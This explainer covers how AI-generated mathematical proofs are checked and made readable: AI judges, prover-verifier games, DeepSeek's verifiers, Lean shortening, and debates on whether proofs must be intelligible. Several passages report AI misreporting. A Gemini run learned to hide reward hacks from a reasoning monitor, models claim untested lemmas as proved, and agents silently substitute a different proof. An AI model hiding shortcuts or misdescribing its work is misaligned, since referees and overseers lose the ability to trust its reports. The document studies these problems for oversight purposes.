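Specialists can't referee every AI proof, so researchers also use language models as graders. *LemmaBench* (2026) tested models on 240 research-level lemmas. An AI judge accepted 7% to 12.3% of their proofs, depending on the model. Expert mathematicians reviewed 44 of the accepted proofs and agreed with the judge in 67% to 83% of cases. They reviewed only 10 to 20 proofs per model, so two or three verdicts could account for much of the difference between models.

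A judge can produce this result even if it seldom accepts a wrong proof. Suppose a model attempts 240 lemmas, the judge accepts 24 proofs, and 18 of those are correct. If the judge missed no correct proofs, there were 222 wrong ones, and it accepted only six of them, or 2.7%. Yet a quarter of the accepted proofs are wrong, because far more attempts were wrong than correct. If most of the attempts had been correct, a judge with the same error rate would have accepted a much smaller share of wrong proofs among its total.

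*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a grading procedure that cut false acceptances of written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5 on research-level computational problems. In the example above, that would reduce the wrong proofs from six to about two, if the judge still accepted all the correct ones. The procedure also raised AI graders' agreement with people about the code accompanying proofs, but only from 54.2% to 63.3%.

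Graders can also disagree because they expect different amounts of detail. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares AI judges with experts on university-level proofs, includes a standard that allows authors to omit steps a specialist would find trivial. A specialist using this standard might pass a proof that a graduate student would reasonably say has a gap. But an AI judge that fills in every missing step itself could pass a proof whose author did not know how to fill them in.

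Using several judges can help, depending on how they vote. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring a unanimous vote made accepted proofs more likely to be correct, while a majority vote accepted more of the correct proofs. The best cheap open-weight judges did as well as leading models on pass-or-fail decisions, at 1% to 10% of the cost.

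How much a panel helps also depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones.

| Panel | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 20% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 97% | 10% |
| All three, independent errors | 73% | 0.8% |
| Three judges that always agree | 90% | 20% |

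Three judges that always agree are no better than one. Real panels probably fall somewhere between independent and identical judges, since different companies' models learn from much of the same text. In Meta's textbook project, the AI checks missed errors that Lean users soon found. The problem can get worse when a system writes many attempts and submits the one its grader scores highest, because the errors that remain will tend to be ones the grader can't detect.

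Human accuracy is harder to measure because these studies treat the experts' verdicts as correct. Experts disagreed about one proof in First Proof's first round, and the gap in the Unbalanced Group Theorem remained for about 40 years. Human referees are still the best standard for new written proofs, but a favourable report from one or two of them is much weaker evidence than a Lean check of the right statement.

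### Masullo's draft

Masullo's 940-page draft on the Riemann hypothesis had both human and AI readers. Masullo began the work as a graduate student at Stanford and spent about 12 years on it. Brian Conrad, Masullo's former supervisor, was the expert who had been reading the draft, and Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that it was "so far looking good". They had planned to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the draft and show it to more experts, but released it early because of Alpöge's announcement.

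财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开* (2026), which draws on a blog post by the mathematical physicist John Baez, describes problems that readers reported within hours in a human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One key calculation might be wrong, and an inference elsewhere did not hold. Readers could see without AI that the part meant to draw the final conclusion contained only a placeholder. Masullo said he knew the draft had many errors and was not ready to submit.

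The draft was also clear enough for people to criticise its structure. Three hours after Vakil posted it, theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician on Mastodon, suggested drastically shortening the last appendix, which was about 100 pages long and mostly covered material topologists already knew.

The speed of these reports doesn't establish how serious the errors were. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, did not take the AI reports of "serious" errors at face value, because ChatGPT often objects strongly to errors that are easy to fix. Persiflage already doubted the proof for other reasons. An AI grader can miss errors or overstate them, so a mathematician still has to decide whether each objection matters and whether the author can answer it. Conrad said the manuscript was undergoing major revisions.

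AI systems may not be much help with those revisions. According to *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* (羅, 2026), Baez noticed that some AI agents sent to fill gaps in Masullo's argument switched to Alpöge and Claude's proof partway through. Astra had done much the same with the cubic polynomial, replacing a broken argument with one that worked. If such an agent produced a valid Lean file, the file would confirm the Riemann hypothesis again without repairing Masullo's argument. Baez thought Masullo's different approach was worth understanding even if it failed.

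Alpöge didn't publish Claude's written version of the Riemann proof, so readers could not point to a doubtful calculation in it or suggest cutting an appendix.

### Does the chain of thought help a referee?

A referee who is stuck on a step in an AI proof can rarely see how the model arrived at it. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs in OpenAI's October release came with the prompts and a record of the model's attempts. These records were compressed summaries, although OpenAI called them "reasoning traces".

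A referee could use a full chain of thought to decide what to check. Suppose the paper applies a published theorem to a continuous function, and the model wrote "only stated for smooth *f*, probably fine" in its chain of thought. The referee would know which reference to check. The chain of thought might also show that the model tested a lemma on a few hundred examples and then presented it as proved.

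Confidence expressed in a chain of thought is much weaker evidence than doubt. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described a valid calculation but not the one it had used, and Astra often leaves relevant reasoning out of its chain of thought. A chain of thought may therefore contain no doubts about a lemma because the model left them out. An error in the chain of thought also doesn't show that the paper is wrong, because the model may have corrected it later.

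Reading the chain of thought could make a referee less careful. If it contains a good reason for a step that the paper leaves unexplained, the referee may fill the gap from memory and pass an incomplete proof. If it contains a persuasive but false reason, the referee may accept the step without working it out. It would be safer to read the paper first, mark the doubtful steps, and consult the chain of thought only for those.

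Researchers could test how much this helps by giving two groups of specialists the flawed proofs from First Proof's second round, and giving only one group the chains of thought too. The original referees found 24 errors in those proofs, so the researchers could count how many each group catches.

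## Can models be trained to write proofs that people can follow?

Training has made AI solutions to school word problems easier for people to check but somewhat less accurate. There is much less evidence that training can produce research proofs that mathematicians learn from.

Developers also have to choose whether to improve the chain of thought, the written proof, or an explanation written afterwards. A chain of thought is useful to a referee only if it still reflects how the model worked, so tidying it can make it less useful. A written proof has to let a reader check every step, however the model found it. A later explanation can skip routine steps and add motivation, but it has to describe the proof correctly.

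### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school word problems, rewarding it only for correct answers, not for readability. Its solutions grew longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid. They became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably.

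To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. The prover is a large model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller one that scores how convincing they are. Each round of the game has four steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from provers in earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives new problems and one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role an incorrect one that does.
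3. A program compares the prover's answers with the known ones, and reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's training examples, and the next round starts with fresh copies of both models.

In the version that worked best, the reward depends on how far the verifier's score is above the average for attempts at the same problem in the same role.

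| Score compared with average | Answer | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 above | correct | +2 | −2 |
| 2 above | wrong | −2 | +2 |
| At or below average | either | −1 | −1 |

In the sneaky role, the prover gives the verifier convincing mistakes to learn from. Kirchner and colleagues proved that, at an equilibrium of an idealised version of the game, the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, the verifier accepts all of them, and no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. Real training only approximates this.

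After several rounds, the contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, and the prover was much more accurate. However, Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that it was right only about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". The reward may contribute to it, because a helpful prover gets −1 for a correct solution that the verifier rates unconvincing, but only −0.5 for a wrong one that scores 0.5 above average.

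The game worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's pretraining compute. With 1/10,000 of the compute, training was unstable and the solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate but poorly legible solutions. The need for a smaller verifier could be a problem in research mathematics, where such a small model might be unable to follow even a well-written proof.

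*Tuning chain of thought* suggests a simpler game, in which developers reward models only for persuading other models, because it should be easier to argue for a correct answer than a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues tried something similar with a single verifier. The prover often learned to persuade it with wrong answers, and they stopped a round once fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right. Retraining generally made the verifiers harder to fool, but a pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people could judge the solutions. The pilot had design flaws, and *Tuning chain of thought* proposes a varied audience rather than a single verifier.

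### Separating the solver from the writer

In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, one text served as both the model's working and its explanation. They suspected that this increased the legibility tax, and suggested having one model solve the problem freely and another rewrite that working as a readable solution.

Kim and Lee tested this idea. They first trained a solver only to reach correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that they would convince a small verifier. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, except in its sneaky role, where it had to argue for a wrong one. They compared the results on school word problems.

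| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in an ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator barely reduced accuracy, and its solutions became shorter and better organised. But Kim and Lee didn't test the solutions on people. They also acknowledge that the single model had to write its solution without reasoning first, which may explain much of its poor score.

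Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the original. This works for word problems, but the answer to a research problem is usually the theorem itself. A translator could pass the test with a different proof of the same theorem, as GPT-6 Astra did when it replaced the proof about symmetric matrices. To learn how the solver proved a theorem, mathematicians would need a test that also compares the main steps.

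Other successors change the verifier instead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes self-proving models, which answer questions from a fixed verifier every time they are used, not only in training. It notes that researchers often assume the checker makes no mistakes. Its own analysis allows for a human checker who may reject good answers and accept bad ones, which is closer to what happens in refereeing.

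### Training on whole proofs

A prover-verifier game needs known answers, but many theorems have no final number to check against. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a verifier to grade entire written proofs. Mathematicians gave sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs.

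The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while reporting an error that wasn't there. DeepSeek therefore trained another model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. With this extra check, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed just as accurate.

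DeepSeek then trained a model to write proofs and assess its own work. If the output had the right format, its reward was

> 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its self-assessment

Suppose a proof has a gap and deserves a score of 0.5. If the model's self-assessment gives that score and correctly identifies the gap, the reward is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.62. If the self-assessment rates the proof as perfect, the reward is at most 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.50. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1, so the reward encourages the model to fix the gap or, if it can't, to report it.

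The resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation. For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, checked each 64 times, and revised the best ones until one passed all 64 checks or the system reached 16 rounds.

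### Does rigour lead to good exposition?

DeepSeek's instructions called for proofs that were "exceptionally comprehensive and easy-to-follow", but the scoring rules mostly measured rigour. A proof lost marks for leaving out details but not for including too many. The rules also required a proof of every cited result, even those from published papers. That makes sense for a competition, but in a research paper it would make the new idea hard to find among pages of known mathematics.

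Under these rules, the induction proof about odd numbers could earn full marks without the growing square. Adding the picture could not raise the score, and might lower it if the verifier misread a loose description as a faulty step. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) warns more generally that rewards for correctness may teach a model to write "safe, verbose proofs" that resemble known ones, and that rewarding proofs just for being unusual could encourage wrong or even longer ones.

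Rigour does help a reader who would otherwise get stuck on a missing step. The self-assessments may help even more. DeepSeek asked the model to discuss the key steps and explain why any it had doubted were correct. A similar assessment might have helped Gómez-Serrano find the important parts of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. But DeepSeek rewarded the model for finding errors accurately in these assessments, not for choosing the steps that would help a mathematician understand the argument.

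Researchers could reward exposition directly if they had a good way to measure it. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) develops a detailed grader for competition proofs that scores only correctness, and leaves readability, clarity and elegance to future work.

### Rewards for a readable chain of thought

Some developers have rewarded features of the chain of thought itself. After R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward to the training of R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines it as

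> number of words in the target language / total number of words

DeepSeek added this fraction to the model's other rewards, so a chain of thought entirely in English receives 0.1 more than one that is 90% English. In the earlier worked example, a bonus of this size almost eliminated shorthand. DeepSeek tested how the reward affected performance on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen that it had trained on R1's output. The reward left the model's performance on mathematics about the same and made it slightly worse at coding.

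The loss of accuracy may be larger for languages that a model knows less well. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning revert to the language that dominated its pretraining. In *Think Natively* (2025), a small multilingual model became more accurate when researchers removed its language-consistency reward, but it then answered every question in English.

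The reward depends on which language the words are in, not on whether they make sense. OpenAI's o3 could earn the maximum for writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", because every word is English. DeepSeek's V3.2 would lose a little for writing 至少, the Chinese for "at least", even where the meaning is clear.

### How a tidier trace can hide more

Developers might also want to penalise bad reasoning in a chain of thought. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the result of doing this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The penalty was for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a weakness in the grading instead of doing the task properly, and it applied to what the model wrote while reasoning.

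*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, although the comparison covers only two runs.

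Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and 126 at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, while the number it did not mention would have grown from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only suspicious words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half. On these assumptions, the suspicious words also declined much faster than the admissions, perhaps because the model described shortcuts more briefly or in milder terms.

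A similar penalty could affect a model's notes on a proof. Suppose a grader accepts 40% of a model's genuine attempts to prove a lemma, but 70% of attempts in which the model tests a few hundred cases and claims the rest without proof. An accepted attempt earns 1, and the developer subtracts 0.4 if the chain of thought mentions the gap.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Tries to prove the lemma | 0.40 |
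| Takes the shortcut and admits it | 0.30 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 0.70 |

The penalty makes an admitted shortcut score lower than a genuine attempt, as the developer intended. But the model can score highest by taking the shortcut without admitting it, and a referee would then lose a useful clue about which lemma to check. Training reinforces attempts that happen to leave out the admission, so this can occur without the model planning to deceive anyone.

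A reward for using one language is less risky because an admission such as "tested only small cases" earns the same as any other English phrase. A reward for sounding clear or confident could be riskier if the grader marks down doubts and false starts. Some models can change how their reasoning looks when asked. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models on a test of this ability. Such a model might satisfy a style reward without changing how it solves problems.

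In Google's post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the accidental run as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can improve the written proof without this risk by training a separate translator for readability and leaving the solver's chain of thought alone. Kirchner and colleagues recommended this partly because they feared that direct pressure on the chain of thought would encourage a model to hide its intentions.

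### Shortening a finished proof

Mathematicians can also ask for a better version of a finished proof. Length is the easiest feature to improve automatically, because a computer can measure it and Lean can confirm that the shorter proof still works. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one AI system's Lean proof of an Olympiad problem, which took up 4,357 lines and was 16 times as long as the ordinary written proof. The paper attributes the length to training that rewards only correctness and so doesn't penalize redundant steps.

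They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to shorten Lean proofs. In one version of the training, a valid proof that was no longer than the original earned

> (old length − new length) / old length

and an invalid one earned nothing. Cutting a proof from 1,000 tokens to 250 therefore earned 0.75. When they used the trained model, they first removed commands that did nothing, then generated many shorter versions, kept the shortest valid one and repeated the process.

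Proofs became 87% shorter on average for a set of mostly school-level competition problems and 57% shorter for Putnam problems. This took 2,432 attempts per proof over eight rounds, and longer proofs were harder to shorten. The average Putnam proof started at only 1,468 tokens, so these results are weak evidence of how much a proof with millions of lines could be shortened. Lean checked 28% of the shortened proofs at least 1.5 times as fast as the originals, and another model learned slightly better from the shortened proofs.

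But short proofs are not always readable. Here is the earlier Lean proof about odd numbers with one step turned into a named lemma:

```lean
import Mathlib

/-- An L-shaped border turns a square of side n into the next square. -/
lemma square_add_border (n : ℕ) :
    n ^ 2 + (2 * n + 1) = (n + 1) ^ 2 := by
  ring

theorem sum_first_odds (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
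  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih, square_add_border]
```

The lemma shows the reader the growing square, but it makes the proof longer. Gu and colleagues' measure ignores comments, so a model trained on it would gain nothing from writing the explanation in a comment, and it would lose reward for adding the lemma. Sernau's readable and compact versions of the Riemann proof show the same conflict between readability and length on a much larger scale.

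To create training examples, Gu and colleagues also had a model turn a written solution into a Lean outline, usually with two to ten main steps, and then made each step a separate theorem. They wanted shorter proofs for the model to practise on, but such an outline could help readers more directly, because a mathematician could use it to decide which parts to read closely.

### Turning Lean into prose

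*AIProver* (2026) includes instructions for a model to translate Lean proofs into textbook-style prose. The model must first write a plan that identifies the key ideas and intermediate lemmas. It then writes the theorem and proof, describing what each lemma states instead of giving only its name in the code. The instructions also forbid the model to invent mathematical facts that are not in the formal proof.

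That rule protects accuracy, but it may limit the explanation. The original Lean proof about odd numbers contains no growing square, so a translator that followed the rule strictly might leave the picture out. Lean code records which steps work but usually not why someone tried them. A translator that could also read the solver's chain of thought might find the reasons there, if the solver had written them down.

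People can add what is missing, as Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu did in their readable Euler paper. Engel's note on the six-dimensional sphere and Sernau's rewrite of the Riemann proof suggest that a few people can make a difficult proof much easier to study within weeks, though nobody has reported how many hours this took.

In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, describes how he uses models to check each other's arguments. When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. He finds that their objections often save time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as proof, because different models can make the same mistakes.

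Someone also has to check that the explanation matches the proof. In the test set for *LeanPRM* (2026), a written proof counts as correct only if its Lean version compiles and a second model confirms that the written steps match the formal ones. This guards against silent corrections like Astra's. But the second model can still miss a mismatch, as the AI checkers did in Meta's textbook project. Researchers could measure how often this happens by training a model to write convincing explanations that misstate one lemma, similar to the sneaky role in prover-verifier games. They would then count how many the checker and human readers catch.

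*Visored* (2026) tries to avoid the mismatch. Its proofs use a restricted form of ordinary mathematical writing that a computer can check directly. A model writes a draft, and the system either accepts it or reports where the check failed. A mathematician can read the same text that the computer checked, with no separate Lean version. The check covers only the logic, so a model could still write an acceptable proof without indicating its main idea.

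### What software research suggests

Programmers have long had to work with correct code they didn't write and can't easily follow. For a PhD thesis in the 1980s, Stan Letovsky analysed what programmers said aloud while maintaining software, to learn how they do this. Letovsky also built a system that searched programs for familiar patterns and replaced each with a reference to a library. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) argues that some of this may apply to AI proofs.

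For example, a programmer who sees code that adds up a list and divides by its length will recognise an average. Replacing that code with the word "average" shortens the program and states its purpose. Mathematicians do the same when they write "group" instead of repeating the definition. Letovsky therefore suggests judging a proof by its length relative to a library of ideas that readers already know.

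An AI system that doesn't detect its own repetition can make a proof much longer. A 40-line argument that occurs 25 times takes up 1,000 lines. Stating it once as a lemma and citing it 25 times takes about 65. The reader also learns that the 25 passages have something in common, which may matter more than the lines saved.

Letovsky, who is not a mathematician, accepts that criteria other than size may matter. One difficulty is that readers know different libraries of theorems, so a proof that cites a deep theorem in one line may be clear to a specialist and useless to a student. The best version therefore depends on the reader, and a model trained to please one kind of reader may write badly for another.

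Research on code also distinguishes several kinds of understanding. Kirchner and colleagues mention tracing what a program does, finding its bugs and summarising its purpose. Their test, which had a 45-second limit, measured only how well people could judge whether a solution was correct. A reader could pass a similar test on a proof and still be unable to explain its main idea.

The maintenance tasks that Letovsky studied suggest a harder test, changing the problem to see whether readers can adapt the proof. Someone who had only checked the induction for odd numbers might not know what to do with 1 + 7 + 19 + 37, but someone who remembered the growing square might think of a growing cube. Each number counts the blocks needed to reach the next size of cube, so the sum is 4³, or 64.

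## What is lost when no one understands a correct proof?

A proof nobody understands can still be useful. Volunteers derived Robin's inequality from the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how Claude had proved the hypothesis. Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about what such a proof lacks. Some say it isn't a proof until people can understand it. Others accept it as a proof but regard understanding as the main reason for doing mathematics. A few are happy to use the theorem now and understand the proof later.

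### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

This argument goes back to the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions never match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps needed five colours and considered the smallest one. That map would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a long list. But each arrangement on the list would imply that an even smaller map also needed five colours, which contradicts the choice of the smallest. This plan is easy to follow, but the published list had nearly 1,500 arrangements, and only a computer could check them all.

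In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a person could go through all of it and confirm each step. He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Appealing to a computer is similar, except that we have good evidence that computers are reliable. Tymoczko thought mathematicians could accept the four-color theorem, but that doing so changed what they meant by "proof", because their confidence now rested partly on evidence about a machine.

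De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask for more than surveyability. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas mathematicians can grasp, share and build on. For them, a genuine proof has to be both. In the past, nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it, but AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede therefore call OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result an answer and doubt that it is yet a solution. They also recognise the opposite failure, in which an author conveys a grand idea but doesn't establish the theorem. Critics in 1993 complained that an important insight of William Thurston's in geometry could become a roadblock for others because the published proofs were incomplete.

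Their later article, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argues that a proof must be intelligible so that people can, in principle, go through it themselves and believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word.

In practice, few mathematicians do this for every theorem they use, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. Hardly anyone has read all 15,000 pages of the classification of finite simple groups. If the classification is a proof because someone has understood each part, then the Riemann code could gradually become a proof as people studied it, even though its text stayed the same. De Toffoli and Duede could avoid this odd result by requiring only that people be *able* to understand a proof. But then the Riemann code may already qualify, since number theorists will probably work it out in time.

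Much of this dispute is about what the word "proof" means. Both sides can agree that the theorem is true and that other mathematicians may rely on it. The definition matters more for deciding what to reward. The Clay Mathematics Institute says it wants a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem because a proof gives understanding as well as certainty.

### What someone who understands a proof can do

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), Thurston attributed the controversy over the four-colour proof to "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". He thought few people had objected because they doubted the theorem. He compared this desire to the experience of printing out the first 10,000 primes and then realising that you didn't want a list of answers.

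Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, makes the idea of understanding more concrete by treating it as a set of abilities. On this account, saying that a student understands complex analysis means that the student can solve certain problems and apply certain theorems correctly.

Avigad compares two proofs of one theorem. The number 5 is a sum of two squares, 2² + 1², and so is 13, which is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 7² + 4². This always works, and one line of algebra proves it:

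> (*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

Anyone can check this by multiplying out the brackets, so the proof is perfectly surveyable. But Avigad finds that it leaves the result mysterious.

The second proof uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. The conjugate of α = *a* + *bi* is *a* − *bi*, and the norm *N*(α) is the product of α and its conjugate. This product equals *a*² + *b*², so a sum of two squares is a norm. The conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates, so *N*(αβ) = *N*(α)*N*(β), and the product of two norms is another norm.

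Someone who understands the second proof can generalise it. Replacing *i* with the square root of −2 changes the norm to *a*² + 2*b*², so the same argument works for numbers of that form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product, 33, is 1² + 2 × 4².

They can also see which assumptions matter. Quaternions are numbers with four parts, and their norm is a sum of four squares. Multiplying two quaternions in a different order can give a different result, which might seem to ruin the proof. The conjugate of αβ is now the conjugate of β times the conjugate of α, so

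> *N*(αβ) = α × β × conj(β) × conj(α) = α × *N*(β) × conj(α) = *N*(α)*N*(β)

The last step works because *N*(β) is an ordinary number and so commutes with α, even though α and β need not commute with each other. The theorem fails for three squares, since 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0², but their product, 15, is not a sum of three squares. No similar number system with three parts can exist.

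The method also applies to other problems. To prove that every positive whole number is a sum of four squares, a mathematician can use the quaternion result to handle products, and then needs to prove the claim only for primes.

With a Lean certificate for the two-square theorem, a mathematician could use the theorem for any two numbers, but the certificate would give them no reason to expect that the theorem also holds for four squares or fails for three.

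Understanding a proof also includes knowing how someone could have found it. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré's observation that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order rather than another. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh gives the example of an Olympiad problem that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved. The task was to find all positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* stays the same for all large *n*. The only answer is *a* = *b* = 1. AlphaProof started by taking remainders after division by *ab* + 1, but Venkatesh couldn't say why it used that number.

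Venkatesh, a number theorist, started by looking at remainders after division by a prime *p*, a habit of the field. Some algebra then led him to suspect that primes dividing *ab* + 1 would keep the greatest common divisor from settling on one value. For such a prime, *b* behaves like −1/*a*. If *n* is one less than a multiple of *p* − 1, *a*ⁿ behaves like 1/*a*, so *p* divides *a*ⁿ + *b*, and for the same reason it divides *b*ⁿ + *a*. If *n* is a multiple of *p* − 1, the two numbers behave like 1 + *b* and 1 + *a*, and *p* can't divide both unless *p* is 2. The greatest common divisor therefore keeps changing. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, it is 3 for odd *n* and 1 for even *n*. The case *p* = 2 needs a separate argument, which uses remainders after division by 4.

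AlphaProof had in effect treated all these primes at once. A reader who sees only its solution has to accept *ab* + 1 as a lucky guess, whereas a reader could try Venkatesh's approach on another problem. Venkatesh adds that a trained number theorist can easily move between the two approaches, so it may be possible to explain a machine's strange choice.

Avigad deliberately ignores whether the abilities involved in understanding a proof belong to a student, a neural network or a whole community, so his account conflicts with the view that only people can understand one. If Claude could adapt its Riemann proof to other *L*-functions, it would have some of the understanding that mathematicians still lack. People could then ask it for the next theorem, but they would depend on it to tell them which theorems were within reach.

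### Is understanding the aim of mathematics?

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

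Mathematicians used to discuss a solution, give talks about it and simplify it until, ideally, a student could read it in a textbook. A solution to a famous problem was also a reliable sign of new ideas. Bessis compares it to a cryptographic proof that its author had made a real conceptual innovation. If a model can solve the problem without producing an idea that people can use, the solution is no longer good evidence of progress. The medallists also fear that mass-producing true-or-false statements could "destroy fertile ground", but they published this prediction too early to have much evidence for it.

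By 16 September the declaration had more than 7,200 signatures. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed with much of it but thought it made one mathematical temperament sound like the right one. Some mathematicians want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while others work on problems in order to understand. Gowers, who is closer to the problem-solvers, thinks mathematics has benefited from having both.

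He does agree that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by showing that the difference between two consecutive cubes is never a cube. These differences are 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on. (The 1 is 1³ − 0³, which the theorem excludes because it only covers positive numbers.) He noticed that the gaps between these numbers, 6, 12 and 18, go up by 6 each time. This didn't prove the theorem, but it helped him understand the pattern much better when he later studied polynomials. He might have missed that lesson if he had been able to look up a machine's proof, though the theorem could still serve as an exercise once proved.

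M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, makes a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded the number of papers and results. He finds it strange to blame machines for efficiently producing what mathematicians chose to reward, and thinks the medallists missed a chance to demand reform of their own institutions.

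### Using a theorem before understanding it

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends the third position in the other response that Proofs and Prompts published. He accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. But mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood, because nobody can master everything. He thinks building on computer-verified AI proofs adds to their tools in the same way. Working out what an AI proof means may take many people, and Nguyen thinks this could usefully force them to decide what is worth understanding.

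He compares famous problems to finding a ship's longitude, which once took enormous intellectual effort and which anyone can now do with GPS. But a GPS user already knows what to ask, and the engineers who built the system know how it works. Mathematicians who use a theorem they don't understand usually have colleagues who do, but at first nobody understood the Riemann proof.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable. People who lack understanding can't tell which question to ask, and an answer supplied on its own is unlikely to be the one they need. He therefore regards an impenetrable solution as "barely progress at all".

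That seems too strong for the Riemann hypothesis, since a proof makes thousands of other results unconditional at once. But those results exist because mathematicians understood the hypothesis long before any proof and spent over a century working out what would follow if it were true. A new theorem from an AI system, about objects nobody has studied, would have no such results depending on it. Nguyen's argument therefore works best for old, famous problems.

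AI may also help people understand mathematics more directly. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, describes using AI to learn about ideas that interested him, and says he would be thrilled with it if it could be frozen at its current level. But Cohn's warning applies here too, because he thinks nobody can gain a deep understanding passively, however good the teacher.

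### Bessis's two layers

Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into two layers. One would be Mathlib, the intelligible library that people maintain. The other, which he calls "Mathslop", would contain results that everyone knows to be correct but whose proofs no human has understood.

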